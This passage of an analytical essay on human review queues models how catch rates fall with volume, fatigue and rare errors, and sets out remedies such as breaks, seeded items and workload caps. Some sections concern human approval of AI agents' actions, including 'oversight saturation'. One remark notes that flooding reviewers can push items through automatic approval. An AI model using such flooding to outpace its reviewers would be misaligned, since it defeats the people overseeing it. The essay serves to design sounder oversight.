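If 8.5% of the items in a queue contain an error and a reviewer approves 98% of the items, that reviewer catches at most 2 / 8.5, or 24%, of the errors. A reviewer who approves 90% could be catching all of them, because the 10% rejected could include every error. When the software assigns items at random, the operator can also compare reviewers. One who rejects far fewer items than the rest is either missing errors or raising fewer false alarms, and checking a small sample of that person's approvals will show which.

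Managers may also track how many rejections were correct, but this doesn't measure how many errors reviewers approved. Grossman and Cormack cite a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. They had found 20% of them on average, even though 79% of the documents they picked were relevant.

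Timing records can reveal some reviewers who approve items without reading them. They can also show a fall in the average review time, which is a reason to test the catch rate, but experienced reviewers can get faster without missing more errors.

Complaints give a minimum count of the errors that escaped, but they are slow and depend on who notices. Customers will probably complain about paying twice but not about paying too little. Wolfe points out that a patient whose disease was missed may never return to the clinic, so nobody there learns of the mistake.

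An operator can estimate escaped errors from customer complaints by first comparing the complaints with an audit. Suppose sampling suggests that 24 errors escape each day and customers report 6 of them. If reports later rise to 9 a day, the number of escaped errors may have risen to about 36. This estimate holds only while customers keep reporting a quarter of the errors, so the operator should repeat the audit whenever the kinds of error or the customers change.

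## Choosing the review volume when the catch rate depends on it

In the section on thresholds, 2,000 items was the cheapest of five queue sizes for the invented stream because reviewers caught 90% of errors regardless of queue size. The result changes if the team has a fixed 1,800 minutes a day and catches fewer errors when it hurries. The table combines the number of errors sent to reviewers at each volume with the assumed catch rates for shorter reviews.

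| Review volume | Routed errors | Catch rate | Yield | Errors approved automatically | Errors reviewers miss | All escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 52.5 |
| 500 | 70 | 92% | 64.7 | 30 | 5.3 | 35.3 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 79% | 67.4 | 15 | 17.6 | 32.6 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 56% | 53.0 | 6 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 16% | 15.6 | 0 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

A queue of 1,000 now stops the most errors. Expanding it to 2,000 puts 9 more errors in front of reviewers, who catch about 5 of them. But reviewers then have half as much time for each item, so they miss about 19 errors among the first 1,000 items that they would have caught with the smaller queue. The larger queue therefore stops about 14 fewer errors a day. Reviewing everything stops a third as many errors as reviewing the riskiest 200 items.

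The best volume may lie between two rows of the table. If the error rate of successive items falls smoothly from about 4% at the 500th to about 2% at the 1,000th, the best queue has around 800 items and stops 68.1 errors a day. Queues of 700 and 1,000 items both come within one error a day of that, so the operator doesn't need to find the exact optimum. Large mistakes matter more, especially if the queue is too long. Halving the queue from 1,000 to 500 lets 2.7 more errors through each day, while doubling it lets through 14.4 more.

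### When to stop widening the queue

The yield is R(n) × q, so it grows only while the percentage rise in routed errors is greater than the percentage fall in the catch rate. To see why, suppose the next item contains an error with probability p, and adding it lowers the catch rate by a small amount Δ. Reviewers gain about pq errors from the new item and lose R(n) × Δ from the others. The yield rises if

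p × q > R(n) × Δ

Dividing both sides by R(n) × q gives

p / R(n) > Δ / q

The left side is the proportional rise in routed errors and the right side is the proportional fall in the catch rate.

| Change in volume | Routed errors | Catch rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 500 | +40% | −3% | +36% |
| 500 to 1,000 | +21% | −14% | +4% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | +11% | −29% | −21% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +6% | −72% | −70% |

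For large changes like these, comparing the two percentages is only approximate, and multiplying the two ratios avoids the problem. For example, an 18% fall in the catch rate cancels out a 21% rise in routed errors, because 1.21 × 0.82 is about 1.

Comparing two review volumes requires only the relative change in the catch rate. If the seeded items are too easy and overstate the catch rate by the same proportion at both volumes, say a tenth, the ratio is still right. But if hurried reviewers still catch the easy seeded items while missing the harder real errors, the test will understate how much a larger queue lowers the catch rate.

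### The hidden cost of one more item

Under the assumed curve, adding one item to a queue of n lowers the catch rate by about

Δ = 0.95 × e^(−1800/n) × 1800/n²

At 1,000 items, Δ is 0.00028. Adding an item takes only a tenth of a second of review time from each of the others, but they contain 85 errors, so reviewers miss an extra 0.024 errors on average. To be worth including, the added item must contribute at least 0.024 caught errors on average. Reviewers catch 79% of errors, so its error probability must be at least 0.024 / 0.79, or about 3%. Adding an item below that level lowers the yield even if its review is free.

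| Current volume | Errors missed elsewhere per added item | Break-even error probability | Error rate of the next items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 6.7% |
| 500 | 0.013 | 1.4% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 2.9% | 0.075% |

The operator should add items when the review volume is 200 or 500, but not when it is 1,000. Each added item can reduce the number of errors reviewers catch in the other items. This loss is almost zero at 200 because reviewers have more time than they need. It peaks near 1,000 and then falls, because overloaded reviewers already miss so many errors that they have fewer catches left to lose. A small loss can therefore also occur in an overloaded queue.

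At 1,000 items, the hidden cost in money is 0.024 × 500, or 12 per item, which is four times the review cost of 3 in the cost rule. Adding both in full would count the same reviewer minutes twice. If the operator pays for extra review time with each extra item, the other items get as much time as before and only the review cost applies. If reviewers' hours are fixed, wages stay the same and only the hidden cost applies.

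The hidden cost depends on how busy reviewers are, so a threshold that is right on average can be too low on a busy afternoon and too high on a quiet morning. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies software that learns when to send questions to experts who have a queue, and treats the cost of sending one more question as dependent on the queue's current state. The software learns the right answer only after an expert has dealt with the question, so a long backlog also delays the feedback that would improve the software.

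### The same problem in weather warnings

Weather forecasters face a similar trade-off. The standard rule is to issue a warning when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of taking precautions and L is the loss if people are caught unprepared. This rule assumes that everyone acts on every warning. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) ask what happens if people respond less often when more warnings are false alarms.

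In this model, the share of people who act on a warning is the warning threshold raised to a power λ. If λ is 0, everyone responds and the standard threshold, C/L, is correct. If λ is larger, people lose patience faster as the threshold falls. The best threshold is then usually above C/L, because each doubtful warning makes people less likely to act on the others.

The best threshold is about 30% instead of 1% when precautions cost 1% of the possible loss, users are mildly impatient (λ of about 0.2), and forecasts are spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%. Using the higher threshold cuts the expected cost by more than half. But the saving is below 5% when users are very impatient and confident forecasts are rare, because users ignore most warnings whatever the forecaster does.

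These figures come from a model, and acting on a storm warning differs from finding an error. Roulston and Smith also admit that researchers know little about how the response actually depends on the threshold. Only the form of the calculation carries over to a review queue. Whenever adding doubtful cases weakens the response to all cases, the best threshold is higher than it would be if each case were considered separately.

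### Adding tiredness

So far the model includes only the loss of time per item. Whether tiredness changes the best volume depends on what makes reviewers tired.

If reviewers tire because of the number of hours they work, tiredness does not change the comparison above. They work 1,800 minutes at every volume, so tiredness lowers every catch rate by roughly the same proportion. Tiredness does matter when the operator extends the shift instead of shortening the reviews.

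Suppose the operator doubles the review time to 3,600 minutes, giving each of 2,000 items 1.8 minutes. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) use a 1997 study of mammogram reading to quantify fatigue. In that study, the share of cancers that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, a relative fall of 15%. If the catch rate is 15% lower throughout the extra time, and errors are spread evenly over the day, the team stops 68.8 errors.

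This is barely better than the 67.4 it stopped in normal hours. Using the longer day to review the original 1,000 items, at 3.6 minutes each, would stop 72.5. So in this example, even an operator who can buy the extra hours does better to use them on the items already in the queue. The 15% allowance for tiredness is pessimistic, since the large English screening study found no detectable decline over 200 women. But even without tiredness, the smaller queue stops more, 78.5 against 74.5.

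If reviewers tire with each decision instead of each minute, a larger queue lowers the catch rate more than the time curve suggests. Turan and Zhang et al. both assume per-decision fatigue in the simulations described below.

### Adding rarer errors

A lower threshold also makes errors rarer in the queue. For a reviewer who treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, this reduces the estimated catch rate from 94% in a queue of 200 to 42% in a queue of 10,000 (see the section on rare errors).

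The next table uses only the relative decline from the queue of 200, because the time curve already includes errors that reviewers fail to see. In the middle column, reviewers have as much time as they need, so they would catch 95% of errors if prevalence had no effect.

| Review volume | Yield, less time only | Yield, rarer errors only | Yield, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
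| 500 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 60.8 |
| 1,000 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 58.7 |
| 2,000 | 53.0 | 68.8 | 40.8 |
| 10,000 | 15.6 | 42.6 | 7.0 |

Either effect alone leaves 1,000 as the best of the five sizes, but together they make 500 slightly better. With rarer errors only, the queues of 1,000 and 2,000 differ by less than 2 errors, so an operator who hires enough staff for a larger queue may gain little or nothing from it. The size of the prevalence effect is also uncertain, especially for documents and code.

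### Counting one effect twice

Multiplying several penalties together is safe only if each describes a separate loss. Suppose the operator lowers the real threshold and measures a catch rate of 69% in the queue of 1,000. That figure already includes the effects of shorter reviews and rarer errors. Applying the prevalence penalty again would count the effect of rarer errors twice and incorrectly lower the estimated yield from 59 to 51.

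The effects can also overlap in reviewers' behaviour, because reviewers who quit early when errors are rare have shorter recorded review times. An operator who estimates the effect of time from those records and then adds a separate penalty for early quitting counts the early quitting twice.

Yu and colleagues considered trust, habituation and a growing backlog as explanations for the rising approval of AI-written code. Reviews that took longer to arrive were only slightly more likely to end in approval, with a correlation of 0.08 that could be chance, so the backlog explanation has little direct support. All three are proposed explanations for the same rise, so a model that deducted a full penalty for each would count it three times.

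*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review, and attributes it to automation bias, decision fatigue and disengagement. The list of possible causes is useful, but adding a number for each would create the same problem. The safest approach is to measure the catch rate at two or three volumes under realistic conditions and use the total. A model of separate causes is more useful for deciding what to fix.

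### How the answer changes with the curve

Nobody has measured how the catch rate changes with review volume in the invented stream, so the operator should check whether the best volume stays the same under other plausible assumptions. The table shows the yield under each assumption.

| Assumption | 200 items | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 47.5 | 64.7 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 15.6 |
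| Reviewers find errors at half the speed | 47.0 | 55.5 | 47.9 | 32.4 | 8.2 |
| Reviewers find errors at twice the speed | 47.5 | 66.5 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 28.7 |
| Each item takes half a minute to open and understand | 47.5 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 29.4 | 0 |
| Reviewers give an item at least 3.6 minutes or skip it | 47.5 | 64.7 | 39.3 | 21.7 | 4.6 |
| Reviewers divide their time by risk in the best way | 47.5 | 65.0 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
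| The catch rate is always 79% | 39.6 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 79.3 |

In the first five rows, the best queue size is either 500 or 1,000. An operator who believes one of these rows applies but doesn't know which could reasonably choose 500. At worst, this stops 12 fewer errors than the best choice, while a queue of 1,000 could stop 25 fewer.

Doubling the speed at which reviewers find errors has the same effect as doubling the team. Even then, a queue of 1,000 items stops more errors than a queue of 2,000. The team would need about 4,500 minutes a day, two and a half times the original amount, before the larger queue stopped more. Hiring in proportion to volume is not enough here, because the added items contain few errors and reviewers would catch more by spending the same hours on the riskier ones.

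Some evidence from software supports the row where reviewers skip items. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts with planted defects and a way to look up the facts. It caught 32% of the defects with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Partial checks therefore helped, but when the AI could choose how many lookups to make, 96% of its reviews used either none or all nine. It also checked more when told that errors were more common. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it shows why an average review time can mislead. An average of 1.8 minutes could mean that every item gets 1.8 minutes or that half get 3.6 and half get none. In the invented queue of 1,000, the first pattern stops 67 errors and the second stops 39.

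People may also fail to speed up as the model assumes. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* shows mathematically that someone who diagnoses a line of customers should settle for less certainty as the line grows. In laboratory experiments, Kremer and de Véricourt, in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, found that people adjusted too little, gathering too little information when the line was short and too much when it was long. If the invented team kept spending 1.8 minutes on each item in a queue of 2,000, it would finish only half. If it had picked those items at random and the system approved the rest at the end of the day, the yield would be 37 instead of 53.

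The risk row shows the opposite result because it assumes that reviewers follow the rule from *Queue & AI* and give low-risk items no time. For the five risk groups in the invented stream, reviewers spend about 3.3 minutes on each of the riskiest 200 items, 1.9 on each of the next 300, 1.1 on each of the next 500 and none on the other 9,000. Adding those 9,000 to the queue doesn't lower the yield, because reviewers ignore them. The yield falls in a larger queue only if reviewers can't tell which items are risky or don't divide their time accordingly.

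The routed-errors curve matters as much as the catch-rate curve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how large a queue should be. In the invented stream, a risk score good enough to put 85 errors in the top 500 items instead of the top 1,000 would raise the best yield to at least 78.5, the same yield as doubling the team and reviewing 1,000 items.

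### When full review is still best

Full review stops the most errors when the catch rate is constant, as in the last row of the table, and it still does if the catch rate falls only slightly as volume grows. In the invented stream, full review stops more errors than a queue of 1,000 if its catch rate is more than 85% of that queue's, and more than a queue of 2,000 if its catch rate is more than 94% of that queue's.

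Full review is also best if the team is large enough. Under the original curve, that requires more than about 28,000 minutes of review a day, almost 16 times the team's 1,800. With 28,000 minutes, reviewers would stop about 89 errors whether they spent 2.8 minutes on each of the 10,000 items or 14 minutes on each of the riskiest 2,000. Above that, full review stops more errors because extra time on the riskiest items no longer helps.

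Breast screening comes closest to this in practice. According to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, yet radiologists have traditionally read them all. The number of cancers found by the English readers described earlier did not detectably fall during long sessions, though *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* cites a study in which the catch rate fell. If volume has little effect on the catch rate, skipping the safest-looking images can save work but won't by itself help radiologists find more cancers.

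Reviewing fewer items may lose very few catches, though. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), which reports the GEMINI study, modelled workflows in which AI replaced the second human reader for some women. One workflow reduced the reading workload by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening had found. Another reduced it by 44% and missed one. These results show that the readings removed can add very little, which matters for cost even where full review finds the most errors. They can't show whether radiologists with less to read would catch more, because the researchers only modelled the workflows.

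### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan simulated the trade-off for AI agents that ask permission before they act, using the same 125 actions as the risk-coverage example in the section on thresholds. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous.

The simulated reviewer's reliability depends only on the number of earlier reviews, ℓ, and a capacity, C:

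reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to the capacity. After that, reliability drops by 2 percentage points with each additional review until it reaches 20%, 40 reviews later. Turan tried every threshold at three capacities.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
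|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When every action went to the reviewer, the share of dangerous actions that got through was 13 to 17 percentage points higher than with the best threshold. As the share of actions reviewed increases, safety rises and then falls, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U.

The best queue continues past the point where the reviewer starts to tire. Reviewing 64% of the actions means 80 reviews, far beyond a capacity of 10 or 25. A reviewer who catches only a fifth of dangerous actions is still better than automatic approval, which catches none. Adding an action to the queue is a mistake only when the harm to later reviews outweighs that gain.

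Capacity mattered more than the threshold in this test. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who saw everything let through 39% of the dangerous actions, slightly fewer than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 and the best possible threshold. Operators should therefore not expect a better threshold to make up for too little review capacity.

Turan says that the inverted U follows from the assumptions about the reviewer and is not a finding about people. The size of the result also depends on the order of the actions, because the simulated reviewer tires as the list goes on. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, full review under the same formula would let through about 61%, 52% and 36% of them instead of 69%, 57% and 39%.

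The percentages in the table also depend on the labels, which are uncertain. A language model simulated three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately about the same actions. Their majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time.

Turan argues that the problem applies to subjective judgements with delayed outcomes and not to work such as bank fraud review, where the truth eventually comes out. That seems too narrow, because a tired reviewer can still miss a fraud even if learning the truth later makes the reviewer's mistakes easier to measure.

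### FALCON: a policy that keeps track of the reviewer's load

Turan's policy uses the same threshold throughout. Zhang and colleagues developed FALCON, a method that assigns each case to either a person or an AI classifier and can change how it assigns cases as the reviewer gets tired.

The simulated person's accuracy rises to a peak during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one set of tests, accuracy started between 70% and 90%, peaked between 80% and 100%, and fell to a minimum between 40% and 50%.

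FALCON counts the cases it has sent to the person, and uses both the image and this count to decide whether the person or the AI should answer the next case. It learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct answer and penalties for giving the person too much or too little work. This training lets it account for the hidden effect described above, where sending the person an easy case now can lead to an error on a hard case later.

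Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, bone tissue and photographs that evoke emotions. When they varied the share of cases sent to the person, FALCON had the best average accuracy on all four sets. Its lead over the best earlier method ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points.

They then tried three fatigue patterns on the everyday objects. The table gives average accuracy across all shares of human work. The last two columns show results for methods not trained on that pattern.

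| Simulated person | FALCON, trained on the pattern | Best earlier method, trained on the pattern | FALCON, not trained on it | Best earlier method, not trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Tires normally | 76.9% | 73.1% | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Tires quickly | 72.4% | 67.4% | 71.7% | 67.5% |

When the methods had trained on the pattern, tracking the load added less than a point if the person stayed accurate and 5 points if the person tired quickly. Zhang and colleagues also note that mixing human and AI decisions did not help when the person stayed accurate. Full review was best in that simulation because the person stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, while the AI alone got 65% right.

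FALCON is an imperfect match for a review queue because it can assign a case to an AI that is more accurate than a tired person. In a queue, items the reviewer doesn't check are approved automatically, which stops no errors, so it makes sense to keep using a tired reviewer for longer. FALCON also maximises correct answers, and in a queue where most items are sound, a policy could score well on that measure while missing most of the errors.

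The reviewers in these tests are simulated, and they make mistakes at random, so they are no more likely to misread a hard image than an easy one. Every case also tires them equally. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with the 1997 mammogram-reading curve instead of an invented one, and FALCON again did best, but they applied the curve to simulated answers about colon tissue. The results show that a policy can use a fatigue curve effectively, even with some error in the curve, but not that reviewers in any real queue follow it.

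### Keeping the volume near the best level

A well-chosen review volume doesn't help if the queue can double overnight. Turan notes that deliberate flooding of reviewers is a known concern in computer security. An operator should therefore treat an unexplained surge as a possible attack as well as a staffing problem.

Capping the number of items admitted each day protects the time available for each review. Naito proposes a cap for institutions that accept submissions from the public. Each identified submitter gets an allowance, and submissions beyond it carry a cost that rises with the total load. Reviewers never work more than a set amount in any period, however many submissions arrive. But the excess submissions have to wait, and checking submitters' identities can create a second queue before the review queue.

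Whether the cap is safe depends on what happens to the items above it. If the system approves them automatically, as under the capacity rule, an attacker can benefit from a surge. If it holds them until reviewers have time, decisions are delayed. For a payment that might be fraudulent, a day's delay is usually less harmful than automatic approval. That may not be true for an urgent medical image, so the operator needs to have extra reviewers on call before a surge.

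## Raising the catch rate without adding reviewers

An operator who can't hire more reviewers can help the existing ones catch more errors, but the remedy has to fit the reason they miss them. A break won't help a reviewer who approves doubtful items because errors are rare, and a bonus won't help one who has 50 seconds to read a ten-page contract. Most remedies also use up review time or produce false alarms. The calculations below account for both in the invented queue of 1,000 items, where reviewers have 1,800 minutes a day and catch 67.4 of the 85 errors.

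### Breaks and changes of task

Breaks make sense when reviewers catch fewer seeded items as a session goes on. In the studies described earlier, baggage screeners' catch rate fell mainly when the pace was fast, and English mammogram readers showed no detectable decline over the course of 200 women's mammograms. An operator should therefore check for a decline before paying for more breaks.

If the invented team took ten minutes off in every hour, it would have 1,500 minutes left for review. Each item would get 1.5 minutes instead of 1.8, and the assumed curve gives a yield of 62.7 errors. The breaks would be worthwhile only if they raised the catch rate from 74% to over 79%. They may also lead to more false alarms, since screening readers in England recalled more women after a break, with no detectable increase in the number of cancers found.

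Rotation gives reviewers a different task instead of a rest. It takes no time away from review if they already have other work, such as phoning customers about rejected payments. The evidence for rotation is indirect. In early vigilance research, even a telephone call could reduce the decline in detection, so a change of activity may help.

### Periodic scores

Reviewers may not notice that they are getting worse. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested whether regularly showing people their score helps. Students watched characters appear about once a second and pressed a key whenever they saw a zero. One in six characters was a zero. Everyone had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, and half of the students also saw a score, which was their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate.

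In an 18-minute version with 99 students, the hit rate fell by about 23 percentage points without the score and 7 with it, based on fitted trends. Sensitivity also fell less with the score (d_z = −0.40) than without it (d_z = −1.09), where d_z is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The score did not noticeably change the number of false alarms.

The score had no detectable benefit in the next experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university who did better at the task from the start. When Robison and colleagues looked at test results across experiments, the score had helped most among students with lower reasoning ability. Scores may therefore do more for struggling reviewers than for good ones, but this is tentative because the researchers had not planned that analysis and the setting had also changed.

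These results can be reconciled with the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, in which feedback after every answer strengthened the prevalence effect. People who get a score for 90 answers learn how well they are doing without being reminded after each answer that targets are rare. Robison and colleagues also kept the share of targets constant, so their experiments could not reveal a prevalence effect.

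Caruso and colleagues mention a mammography experiment in which feedback summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. An operator should periodically give reviewers their catch rate and false-alarm rate together, and avoid showing a "correct" message after every approval.

In a real queue, the score has to come from seeded or audited items. If a reviewer has seen only five seeded errors, each miss moves the score by 20 points. Weekly scores would be steadier, but the experiments did not test intervals that long.

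### Making errors less rare

If reviewers have become too strict about what counts as an error, an operator can show them errors more often. In a 2007 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained weapons. The researchers interrupted the search with ten bursts of 40 bags, half with a weapon, and gave feedback only during the bursts. As Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people then missed no more weapons in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. But they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without them stayed about the same.

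Later tests with professionals were more encouraging. Bursts of frequent targets made cervical cytologists and newly trained airport screeners more willing to report a target and improved their sensitivity. Hopkin adds in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners kept their improvement when threats became rare again. The improvement may not last long, since Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the effect wore off within a few dozen searches.

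Seeded items can spread the same experience over the whole shift. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in a search for a letter T, with 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Both methods improved detection by similar amounts.

The seeded errors have to resemble the real ones. In another experiment, people searched for both a T and an O. When every seeded display contained the same letter, detection of the other letter did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the result. Seeding invoices with wrong totals may therefore help reviewers find wrong totals but not fictional suppliers.

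In the last experiment, people found 74.4% of targets in blocks with seeded displays and 68.7% in blocks without them, a relative increase of about 8%. Feedback on the seeded displays was not essential, but Becker and colleagues recommend it because it shows people the errors they missed.

That experiment added one seeded display for every three ordinary ones and set no time limit. Reviewers with fixed hours would have to spend less time on real items to make room for the seeded ones. The next table shows how much the catch rate in the invented queue would have to rise, relative to its value at the shorter review time, to make up for the lost time.

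| Test items added to 1,000 | Minutes per item | Real errors stopped, with no benefit from the test items | Relative rise in catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.71 | 66.2 | 2% |
| 200 | 1.50 | 62.7 | 7% |
| 333 | 1.35 | 59.8 | 13% |
| 400 | 1.29 | 58.4 | 15% |

An 8% gain would not make up for the time spent reviewing 333 seeded items. Fifty seeded errors would take much less time and raise prevalence from 8.5% to 12.9%, but whether they help depends on how strict reviewers already are. The following estimates use the best-criterion formula with a d' of 2 and allow for the time lost to seeded items.

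| How the reviewer weighs a miss | Real errors stopped, before and after | Sound items rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 36 to 43 | 13 to 23 |
| Nine times a false alarm | 70 to 73 | 126 to 179 |

With a loss of 500 per escaped error and 40 per false alarm, seeding reduces the total loss by about 3,100 a day for the strict reviewer in the first row. It slightly increases the loss for the reviewer in the second row, who already rejected items readily. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate before adding seeded items to raise the catch rate.

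### Catch trials against double screening

Chen and Howe tested a more drastic use of seeded items, which they call catch trials. In breast screening in Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe proposed having one first reader instead of two and using the time saved to show that reader extra images that all contain a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

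Chen and Howe tested the idea with artificial images on volunteers, mostly undergraduates. When the images were blurred discs that looked somewhat like tumours, the volunteers probably found more targets than under double screening, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets was about the same. The results were better with letters, which were easier to distinguish from the background, but still unclear. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

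The comparison is imperfect because the two procedures also confirmed suspicions differently. Under double screening, one reviewer decided the disputed cases. With catch trials, a second reviewer looked at any suspicion that the first had dismissed, and either reviewer could confirm it. This difference alone could raise both detections and false alarms. The size of the effect is also uncertain because only about 14 people made the initial readings.

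False alarms were very rare in Becker and colleagues' experiments, probably because a T is easy to tell from an L on a close look. Seeding is likely to cause the fewest false alarms where a reviewer can easily confirm a suspected error, such as a wrong bank account number. It is riskier where many sound items look suspicious.

### Asking for the most suspicious part

In the three experiments of *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues changed the question by asking participants to pick the object most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. Participants then found rare targets about as well as common ones.

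This doesn't work as a review decision, because people pick something even when nothing is wrong. In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, asking people whether the object they had picked was really a target. They report that the prevalence effect returned at this step. The same happened with videos of road hazards. People located the hazards however rare they were, but when hazards were rare, they were less likely to say they would need to respond.

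The method may still help with long documents, where reviewers can stop reading before they reach the error. A reviewer could mark the most doubtful line of every invoice, and software could check that line against the supplier's records. If the same reviewer makes the final decision, the strict criterion will probably remain.

Slowing people down has a poor record. Becker and colleagues list forced delays among the remedies that failed, along with showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. An operator may do better by choosing who reviews items with rare errors. Peltier and Becker found that scores on a short search test with targets in half of the displays correlated at 0.67 with scores when targets were rare. The test had only 54 scored displays, so an operator could run something similar in less than an hour. However, the evidence comes from students looking for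 letters.

### Capping each reviewer's workload

US federal rules for medical laboratories cap the workload in cytology, the examination of cells for signs of disease such as cervical cancer. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, even across several laboratories. The limit falls in proportion for people who spend less than eight hours on slides, so someone who works four hours may examine 50. A person working at the limit has an average of 4.8 minutes for each slide.

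The rules set 100 as a maximum, not a target, and require supervisors to set a personal limit for each screener. In 2010, Elsheikh and colleagues reported that accuracy fell significantly when screeners examined more than 100 slides a day with an imaging system. That result is some reason for caution above 100, but it does not show that 100 is the best limit or that 90 is safe for everyone.

The number doesn't apply to invoices or code, but the proportional rule is worth copying. If the invented team has five people who each review for six hours, a cap of 200 items per person gives an average of 1.8 minutes per item. Without a rule about hours, someone could rush through all 200 in the morning and still stay within the cap.

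### What happens above the cap

Once reviewers are full, the system can approve the remaining items, hold them for later or reject them. The cheapest choice depends on the probability of an error, p. With L as the loss from an escaped error, a as the cost of a false alarm, k as the cost of a review and h as the cost of delay, the expected costs for one item are

- automatic approval: pL
- holding for later review: h + k + p(1 − q)L
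- automatic rejection: (1 − p)a

The formula for holding leaves out the reviewer's false alarms. The table uses the invented costs from earlier (L = 500, a = 40 and k = 3) and a catch rate of 79%.

| Cost of delaying one item | Approve if p is | Hold if p is | Reject if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 2% | 2% to 22% | above 22% |
| 20 | below 6% | 6% to 12% | above 12% |
| 40 | below 7.4% | never | above 7.4% |

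Holding items works only if reviewers will have spare time later. Otherwise the operator has to approve or reject some of them.

When more items qualify for review than reviewers can take, the choice of which items to leave out can matter more than what happens to those items. Suppose 2,000 items qualify and reviewers can take 1,000. If the system approves the 1,000 lowest-scoring items without review, 9 errors escape, compared with 47 if it approves the last 1,000 to arrive and errors are spread evenly over the day. The operator should also check a sample of the items approved without review, because a new kind of fraud can have low scores.

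### One long review or two short ones

If each item gets 1.8 minutes of review, one person can use all of it or two people can spend 0.9 minutes each. On the assumed curve, the single review catches 79% of errors and each short review catches 56%. If the short reviews are independent, both miss an error 19% of the time (0.44 × 0.44), so together they catch 81%.

That small advantage depends on an unlikely assumption. The curve includes 5% of errors that a reviewer never finds, and two independent reviewers would rarely be blind to the same ones. If they are blind to exactly the same 5%, the combined catch rate is

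0.95 × (1 − e^(−0.9) × e^(−0.9)) = 0.95 × (1 − e^(−1.8)) = 79%

When two reviewers have the same training and the same information, their combined catch rate is probably closer to that of a single review than to that of two independent reviews. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets, though Becker and colleagues note that findings are mixed on whether a second searcher reduces the prevalence effect.

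Double review looks worse when setup time is included. If each person needs half a minute to open and understand the item, the single reviewer has 1.3 minutes left to search and catches 69% of errors. In the two short reviews, each person has 0.4 minutes to search, and together they catch 52% if they share the blind spot.

False alarms also increase if either person can reject an item. If each independently rejects 5% of sound items, together they reject almost 10%. Requiring both to reject would reduce false alarms but also cut the catch rate to about a third. An additional person can settle disagreements, but this takes more review time.

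One longer review is therefore the better default, but two reviews make more sense when the reviewers can catch different errors, for example if one knows the contract terms and the other knows the prices.

### Ordering, grouping and removing items

Putting the riskiest items first helps most when reviewers may not finish. Suppose they spend 3.6 minutes on each item and complete only 500 of the 1,000. They stop 65 errors if they start with the riskiest and 39 if they work in random order. Starting with the riskiest might leave low-scoring items waiting forever, so the operator needs to set a maximum wait, after which an item moves up or the overflow rule applies.

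When reviewers finish the whole queue, order matters less. In English breast screening, reversing the order for the second reader made no detectable difference to cancer detection. Working from the highest risk to the lowest also leaves the items least likely to contain errors for the end of the day, when reviewers may be tired. An operator can use risk to decide which items reviewers must finish that day and then shuffle those items.

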